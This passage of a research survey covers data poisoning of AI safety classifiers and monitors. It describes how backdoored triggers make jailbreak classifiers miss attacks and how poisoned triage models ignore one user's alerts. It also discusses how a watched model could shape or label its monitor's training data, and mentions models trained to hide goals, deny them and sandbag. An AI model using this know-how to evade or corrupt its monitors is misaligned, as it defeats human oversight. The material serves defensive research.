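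The screening model also tried to repair the examples it flagged, with poor results. Of the poisoned examples it caught, it deleted the entire text of 35% and left traces of the poison in 56%. Discarding flagged examples seems safer, and the loss would usually be small because Rapid Response can work from a single example of each strategy. But if the only example of a new strategy is flagged, a person should check it before the developer discards it.

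The second defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The poison had made the classifier flag 98% of harmless questions about professional law, and using Meta SecAlign reduced this to 0%.

The result is striking, but the test covered only one subject and only poison meant to cause false alarms, so it does not show whether the hardened generator would also prevent misses. The generator also cannot stop poison that reaches the training data by another route. When the researchers put poisoned records directly into the data, the classifier still learnt the backdoor.

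The researchers also caution that their attacks were fixed and written by hand. An adaptive adversary could probably get past both defences more often than the reported 10.3% and 0% of the time, and the researchers cite other work that has defeated Meta SecAlign and various detectors.

### Whether tests would reveal the poison

A developer who fails to keep poison out of the training data may still notice that the new classifier performs worse. Bowers and colleagues examined this by training an open model, Qwen3 8B, to detect requests for help with biological harm. They compared the miss rates of clean and backdoored classifiers on several sets of attacks that did not contain the trigger.

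Backdoored classifiers missed more attacks than clean ones did when the attacks included prompt injections, which here means text disguised as an instruction or notice to get a request past the classifier. A developer who tested for this could have noticed it. The backdoored classifiers showed no clear loss on attacks without prompt injections. The trigger resembled a prompt injection, which probably explains the difference.

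This warning sign was much weaker when the training data included correctly labelled prompt injections in 1% of harmful and 1% of harmless examples. Backdoored classifiers often did as well as clean ones in that case, though not in every run. A production classifier may well be trained on such examples, because this helps it resist a common type of attack. On a version of Anthropic's internal classifier, poisoning caused at most a small drop in performance on both easy and hard jailbreaks, but the researchers trained only one model at each level of poison.

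Testing is thus most likely to reveal a backdoor when the test attacks resemble the trigger, which the defender does not know. Human testers might do better than the fixed sets of attacks Bowers and colleagues used, because they adjust their attacks after each failure and might find a weak spot near the trigger. The researchers also suggest that an automated search could use the classifier's scores to guess the trigger, but they did not try it.

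False alarms on a chosen subject are easier to find if the developer looks at subjects separately. Suppose a classifier normally refuses 0.05% of harmless traffic, and poison makes it refuse every question on a subject that accounts for 0.5% of that traffic. The overall refusal rate rises to about 0.55%, which would be hard to miss. If the subject accounts for only 0.005% of the traffic, the rate rises to about 0.055%, and only a test on that subject would show the problem.

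### A misleading score in alert triage

Security teams face a similar problem when they use language models to decide which alerts deserve attention. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagined a team that adopts an outside fine-tuned model because it scores well on a benchmark. They trained two small models on synthetic alerts, with and without poisoned data meant to make the models dismiss malicious alerts from one user.

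| Model | Training | Overall accuracy | Malicious alerts from the chosen user dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a poisoned model can look like a large improvement over an untuned one while ignoring every attack from one user. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because it dismissed 71% of the alerts for these attacks even without poisoning.

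The overall scores are also less impressive than they look, because about 85% of the alerts in the clean dataset were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would score about 85%. The two poisoned models have identical scores, and either score plus the untuned Qwen's equals 100%. We would expect this if the untuned model flagged every alert and the poisoned models dismissed every alert. In that case, the poison would have produced useless monitors rather than selective backdoors. A separate miss rate for other users' alerts would settle the question, but the study doesn't report one. A team could spot a monitor that dismisses everything by measuring misses and false alarms separately, but it would have to check each user separately to find a selective backdoor.

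### Voting among safety classifiers

In partitioned training, each voting model learns from a separate part of the data. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method on a safety classifier. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues averages the scores of a probe and a larger classifier, but both learn from the same pool of data, so a poisoned record can affect both.

The closest test is on models that write text. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of the data used to teach a model which answers people prefer. They compared a single model trained on all the data with 20 models that were each trained on one part of it and voted on each word or part of a word. For three target subjects, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7% against the single model to 1.49% against the vote, from 24.3% to 1.56%,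 and from 9.08% to zero.

With so much poison, most of the 20 parts probably contained some, so a clean majority is unlikely to explain the result. Each voting model was trained on far fewer poisoned records than the single model, which may have mattered more than the proportion of its data that was poisoned. The attack was an existing one, and an adversary who tailored an attack to the voting scheme might do better.

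A guarantee for a safety classifier would require a lot of training data. To withstand 32 poisoned records, a developer needs at least 65 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data, that all vote the same way. Splitting the 33,000 examples used by Bowers and colleagues this way would leave each classifier with about 500, and in that study even classifiers trained on 8,000 clean examples were less robust than those trained on more. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a few large parts can give stronger guarantees than many small ones when the individual classifiers are robust, so fewer classifiers might be enough. But its certificates cover only changed labels and apply to extremely wide networks, so they would not protect a developer against users who write the examples.

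Probes might make voting practical by reducing the computation it requires. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. At that rate, 65 probes would need about 0.3% as much computation as the classifier. They also found that training a probe on more than about a quarter of their data did not improve it. It is unknown whether a probe would still work if trained on one sixty-fifth of the data.

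A developer who combined voting with Rapid Response would have to divide the submitted jailbreaks into parts before generating variants. Otherwise, variants of one poisoned submission could reach every voter. Keeping all submissions from one account in the same part would further limit an adversary's reach.

### Speed, generalisation and robustness

*Rapid Poison* claims that a rapid-response system cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist manipulated training data all at once. A plausible reason is that generating variants lets the classifier learn from very few examples but also multiplies the poisoned ones. The classifier then generalises from them to inputs the adversary never submitted.

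However, the claim is an interpretation of the experiments, and the researchers did not measure how much of one property a developer must give up to gain another. Their hardened generator removed the false alarms without adding a step to the pipeline, but they did not report how well the resulting classifier blocked new jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much protection was lost, if any. They expect specialised generators to write worse variants than the best general models. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the lower quality would be tolerable, because the number of variants mattered much more than the generator's quality, but none of the generators in that study had been hardened.

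The conflict also depends on who writes the training text. A developer who understands a new jailbreak can describe the technique in its own words and have a trusted model write the examples, as in the constitutional approach. This keeps the adversary's text out of the training data, although the adversary still influences which techniques the developer describes. Anthropic says it can rapidly adapt a constitution to new attacks. No published test compares this approach with Rapid Response on the same jailbreaks, so it is unclear how much speed or protection a developer would lose by using it.

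A developer could also respond in two steps, using text patterns for immediate protection against new jailbreaks and retraining the classifier only after checking the examples. Peng and colleagues also tested such patterns, which a language model wrote to match new jailbreaks. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success of attacks using the same strategies more than 15-fold, but they did considerably worse on altered versions. Adversaries who alter a jailbreak would therefore have a better chance of getting through until the classifier is retrained. Staff can read a pattern and withdraw it if it blocks harmless prompts.

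## Data written or labelled by the model being watched

A developer that collects jailbreaks from users can limit how many it accepts from each account, but the AI model that a monitor watches may have written and labelled all of the monitor's training data. If a fault appears throughout the model's work, the monitor can then classify it as normal.

### Three routes into the training data

A monitor may be trained on the behaviour of the model it watches. An anomaly detector for AI agents learns what is normal from logs of the agents' actions. If the agents have routinely opened files that their tasks did not require, the detector learns to treat this as normal.

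The model may also label the data. Developers have more transcripts than people can read, so they ask a language model to label them, and the most capable model available may be the one they want to watch. A monitor trained on those labels learns any mistake the model makes consistently.

Finally, because real misbehaviour is rare, the model may write synthetic examples of it. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors trained on synthetic transcripts to detect scheming, in which a model pursues aims it hides from its overseers. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which presents software for generating safety data, warns that a model simply asked for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own safety training rather than the policy the developer wants to enforce. Many of these examples are harmless, and a classifier trained to label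 them unsafe would raise false alarms.

Which model writes the training data can matter even when the examples look harmless. For *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Gemini and Claude models wrote records of an agent at work, following the same harmless instructions for the same tasks. Agents later leaked information in 15.5% of tests when trained on Gemini's records, 11.0% when trained on Claude's, and 4.6% without this training. The gap between Gemini and Claude is modest, and the study trained agents rather than monitors.

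### Voting and filtering with a single source

If one model wrote all the transcripts, every detector trained on a slice of them learns that model's patterns. Voting among the detectors then fails, as it did when Cretu and colleagues planted an attack in every slice. Cutting the data into more slices does not help, because the same model wrote all of them.

Dividing the data by source can help. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, trained a separate language model on each source's data. They then had the models jointly write new training answers, one token at a time, and trained a new model on those answers. In the simplest version, a token's score is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. If one model gives an unwanted word a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.01, the word's score is 0.01, before the scores are rescaled to add up to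 one. But if both sources contain the fault and both models give the word 0.90, the word is still likely to appear in the new answers.

Narang and colleagues report that this method suppressed planted phrases, hidden preferences for animals and unsafe medical advice, while the new model kept the skills the sources were meant to teach. They assume that the developer knows which source supplied each record, and that more sources support the wanted behaviour than any single unwanted one. A developer who uses one model for everything has only one source. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, which is doubtful for versions of the same model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that the method does not stop a model trained on any one of the datasets from picking up that dataset's hidden trait.

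Filtering has a similar problem because most statistical filters treat the majority of records as normal. Suppose a model took an unauthorised action in 1,000 transcripts, described it as approved in 900 of them and reported it accurately in the other 100. A filter that drops the most unusual 10% could remove all the accurate reports.

A second language model could judge each transcript without comparing it with the majority. But *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* points out that filtering transcripts is very similar to monitoring. A developer with a judge good enough to clean the transcripts may already have a good monitor, although training a cheaper one could still be worthwhile.

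### What experiments have shown

*Phantom Transfer* and the studies of subliminal learning found that models can pick up hidden traits from text that filters miss. The evidence is strongest when the same model writes the data and then trains on it. Gisler and colleagues describe the results for transfer between different models as mixed. Building a monitor from the same base model as the model it watches is therefore probably riskier than building it from a different one.

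Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Africa and Mani (2026) left the effect out when planning the experiments for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets.

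*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that seven traits generally faded or held steady, rather than growing stronger as feared, when each model trained the next over repeated generations. In the rare runs where a trait did grow stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer might notice.

The greater fear is that a model might deliberately shape the data so that its monitor misses later misbehaviour. None of these studies shows a model doing so. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on behalf of an attacker, but might soon develop them. *Telling FIBS*, published four months later, lists recent incidents in which AI agents escaped test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. They make the fear more plausible, but they are not evidence that a model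 has tampered with its monitor's training data.

### Training on a model's own labels

Africa and Mani studied the effects of training a model on its own answers. They first trained open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways. The models then answered new prompts, and in most versions they also chose or revised their answers before training on them.

The effect depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) became less common in 63% of runs, and emergent misalignment (much broader misbehaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples) in 72%. Sycophancy, here agreeing with users' wrong answers, became less common in only 25%. Reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews fell in half of the runs, as would be expected by chance.

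Africa and Mani suggest that self-training weakens erratic faults and reinforces consistent ones. The sycophantic models always praised the user in much the same way, while the reward hacking took many forms. This is worrying if the watched model labels a monitor's data, because a model is also least likely to correct its consistent faults when it checks its own work. However, the sycophantic models had learnt the fault from only about 20 examples, and sycophancy hardly changed in a model that had already been through ordinary instruction training.

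They also proved when choosing among a model's answers raises the share that are faulty. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are faulty, and it writes three answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If faulty answers always score higher than sound ones, the faulty share rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If sound answers always score higher, the share falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the share stays at 20%.

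In most of the experiments, the score had little to do with the fault, but behaviour still changed. Reward hacking fell even when the model wrote only one answer and had no others to choose from. Africa and Mani therefore think the main cause was the overall style and content of the generated answers. However, they found signs that choosing and revising answers contributed to sycophancy, because training on single unrevised answers did not increase it on average.

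The most surprising result came from changing the labeller. In their reward-hacking test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Africa and Mani replaced some of the model's own labels with labels from either an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had not learnt to hack rewards or a stronger 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average change in the rate of reward hacking.

| Share of labels replaced | Labels from the 8B model | Labels from the 70B model |
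|---|---|---|
| 0% | −19.5% | −24.9% |
| 25% | −27.8% | −11.7% |
| 50% | −39.0% | −2.4% |

The weaker labeller doubled the improvement, while the stronger one almost eliminated it. These changes must be relative, because the rate started at 22.78% and could not have fallen by 39 percentage points. On that reading, the rate fell to about 14% when the weaker model supplied half the labels and to about 22% when the stronger one did.

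The first row gives a rough idea of the noise. No labels were replaced there in either column, so the two figures should be equal, but they differ by more than five points. The trend in each column is larger than this gap. Africa and Mani suggest that the weaker model's labels may have been more varied, or closer to what the trained model would write, but they did not test either explanation. The paper is inconsistent about whether the weaker labeller had received instruction training.

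This result is a reason to compare labellers on trusted data instead of assuming that the strongest will do best. It does not show that weak labellers produce better monitors, because the study trained models to answer prompts rather than detect attacks, and this test covered one fault in one small model. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a consistent fault, like sycophancy, but they did not test it.

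### Probes that confuse truth with the expected answer

A monitor can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this for probes, which read a model's internal activations. Developers hope to use probes as lie detectors, but their labelled examples may all come from situations in which the model tells the truth.

In Jayabahu's game, the model knows a secret bit, which is either 0 or 1. It should tell the bit to an ally and tell a rival the opposite. There are four cases:

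| Row | Who asks | True bit | Answer the task prescribes | In the probe's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| 4 | Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

The developer wants a probe that reads the true bit and trains it on rows 1 and 2. In those rows the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe that reads either one gets a perfect score. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More examples from allies would not help, because the true bit and the prescribed answer would still match.

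A probe that learnt the truth and one that learnt the prescribed answer give different readings only when the model answers a rival. In row 3, the model tells the rival 1, and the first probe reads 0 while the second reads 1. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever the probe's reading differs from the model's answer, it catches the lie with the first probe but misses it with the second. The same happens in row 4.

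Jayabahu trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained only on conversations with allies, using the model's final layer, had an average AUROC of 0.6% at reading the true bit in conversations with rivals, which means they ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 100% on the same activations, so the true bit was still there to be read. A developer who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had hidden or lost it.

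The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating truth from the prescribed answer. Probes trained on allies do not always fail. They scored 81.5% and 96.9% in two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probes may have read a stored copy of it. When models had to work out the bit themselves, probes trained on both groups still recovered it in the deeper layers of some models, but none of those models lied reliably. The main experiments also used single-token answers. The biggest practical difficulty is that the remedy needs labelled examples of deception, and a developer may have none from a model it has not yet caught lying.

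Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a related problem with probes for ordinary mistakes. A model's judgement of whether an answer is correct is usually right, so a probe trained to detect correctness may detect that judgement instead. Lu tested probes for four models on mathematics and film answers that the model had misjudged with high confidence. Probes trained on one subject and tested on the other followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons, even though their training labels came from answer keys.

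Following the model's judgement may be acceptable in a lie detector, since a model that gives a wrong answer it believes is not lying. It is a serious fault in a monitor for harmful actions, which would accept a faulty justification like the one Mythos 5 gave.

### Labels that follow from the context

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, offers a way to obtain examples of deception without first catching the watched model deceiving anyone. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, collected 163,016 transcripts in which the text usually shows whether a statement is false. For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the assistant then says that it passed.

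About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. The assistant gives an honest or a deceptive answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a deceptive one, and the reverse holds for "no". A probe therefore cannot succeed by recognising one of the words or by learning only whether the first answer was honest. This variety removes some of the shortcuts that aliasing creates, although the study did not test Jayabahu's game.

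The watched models had little influence on these data. Only two of the models the researchers probed had written any of the transcripts, and they contributed 3% and 0.7% of the total. Other language models helped to filter the labels. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, treating a Claude model's verdicts as correct.

The researchers then tested the probes on AI agents given a normal task and a hidden, harmful one. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions scored 97.7% and 97.6%. The gap was larger at a false alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a text monitor built on Kimi K3 did.

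These results probably overstate the probes' performance somewhat. The researchers set the thresholds on the test data, and the agents had instructions to pursue the hidden task. On BashArena, a broad question about misbehaviour caused too many false alarms, so the probes instead read the model's activations after a question about a hidden side task, which an operator would not always know to ask about.

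A harder test used eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. Such a denial can't be detected from the text alone, because a model without the goal could truthfully say the same words. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for the last, which had learnt to do badly at mathematics on purpose. This rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. A simpler measure, based on how likely the model was to admit to lying when asked, did about as well as the probe in the median case.

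One of the eight models promoted a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to those customers, at a false alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% of its denials to free users, with whom it had learnt to behave normally. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-tier" persona may in some sense believe that it has no such goal. Trustworthy labels therefore do not guarantee detection, because the probe still depends on how the watched model represents its own statements at that moment.

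### Records, trusted tests and audits

If neither voting nor filtering can repair data from a bad source, the developer has to secure the source. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) includes a misaligned AI system among the possible attackers. It proposes that developers track all training data in a tamper-proof way, audit each model after training and prevent anyone from swapping the audited model for another. The note is about AI models in general, but a monitor needs the same protection.

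A developer can make a record tamper-evident by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry changes all the later hashes, so the developer can detect the change by comparing the latest hash with a copy that the watched model cannot alter. For a monitor, each entry should identify the model version that wrote the record, the prompt it received and whoever assigned the label. IAPS recommends auditable records of training data, along with access controls and tamper-proof logs.

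The developer can use such records to find data that someone added or altered without permission. If a model later proves untrustworthy, the developer can also use them to find everything it wrote or labelled, remove it and retrain the monitor. However, a properly recorded transcript may still be harmful. Forethought therefore suggests that the developer be extra careful with data generated during training and use them only after tracking and checking their origin.

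Recording the data's history takes storage and engineering work, and causes delay. Developers must also start early, because they cannot reconstruct a missing history later. If one model wrote 40% of the training data, removing that data could leave too few examples to train the monitor.

Records are more useful alongside trusted data held back for testing, which Forethought's plan does not specifically include. People or an independent source should label this data, and the watched model should have no access to it. The data also needs to include cases the watched model gets wrong. If the model labels 97% of 1,000 trusted transcripts correctly, a monitor that copies its verdicts will also score 97%, but it will fail on all 30 transcripts the model mislabelled. Scoring those 30 separately would reveal the problem.

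If the model is wrong about 3% of transcripts, people have to review about 1,000 to find 30 mistakes, which takes about 33 hours at two minutes each. If the developer then trains on these transcripts, they no longer provide an independent test. A small sample may also miss rare faults. If a blind spot covers 1% of attacks, a random sample of 300 attacks has about a 95% chance of including at least one attack from the blind spot, but a sample of 50 has about a 39% chance. In practice, defenders don't know exactly which inputs a model will meet in use. If they did, they could test them all, as a footnote in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* points out.

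Audits after training can find faults that no check of the data revealed. Auditors may question the model, test it in unusual situations or examine its activations, and they can use the saved training data for clues about what to look for. In January 2026, Forethought believed that audits based on behaviour alone could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that loyalties limited to narrow circumstances could escape such audits. The choice of test situations can also matter a lot. For example, a probe-based audit of the model that promoted a company only to business customers would have missed almost all of the model's false denials if it had tested only free users.

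Forethought suggests keeping some details of the audit secret and testing directly for particular hidden goals, since few people or groups may be in a position to plant one. It also warns about false alarms, because most training runs will not be poisoned. If one monitor in 100 is compromised, and an audit flags 90% of compromised monitors and 5% of sound ones, about 85% of the flagged monitors will be sound, and each may need a lengthy investigation or retraining.

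Forethought expects that audits without full records of the training data will eventually be too weak to prevent the most serious attacks, and that developers with such records will have a strong advantage. No experiment has yet tested these predictions. When it published the note, Forethought also suspected that leading AI companies did not yet reliably prevent someone from replacing a deployed model, so an attacker might be able to replace a monitor without needing to poison its training data.
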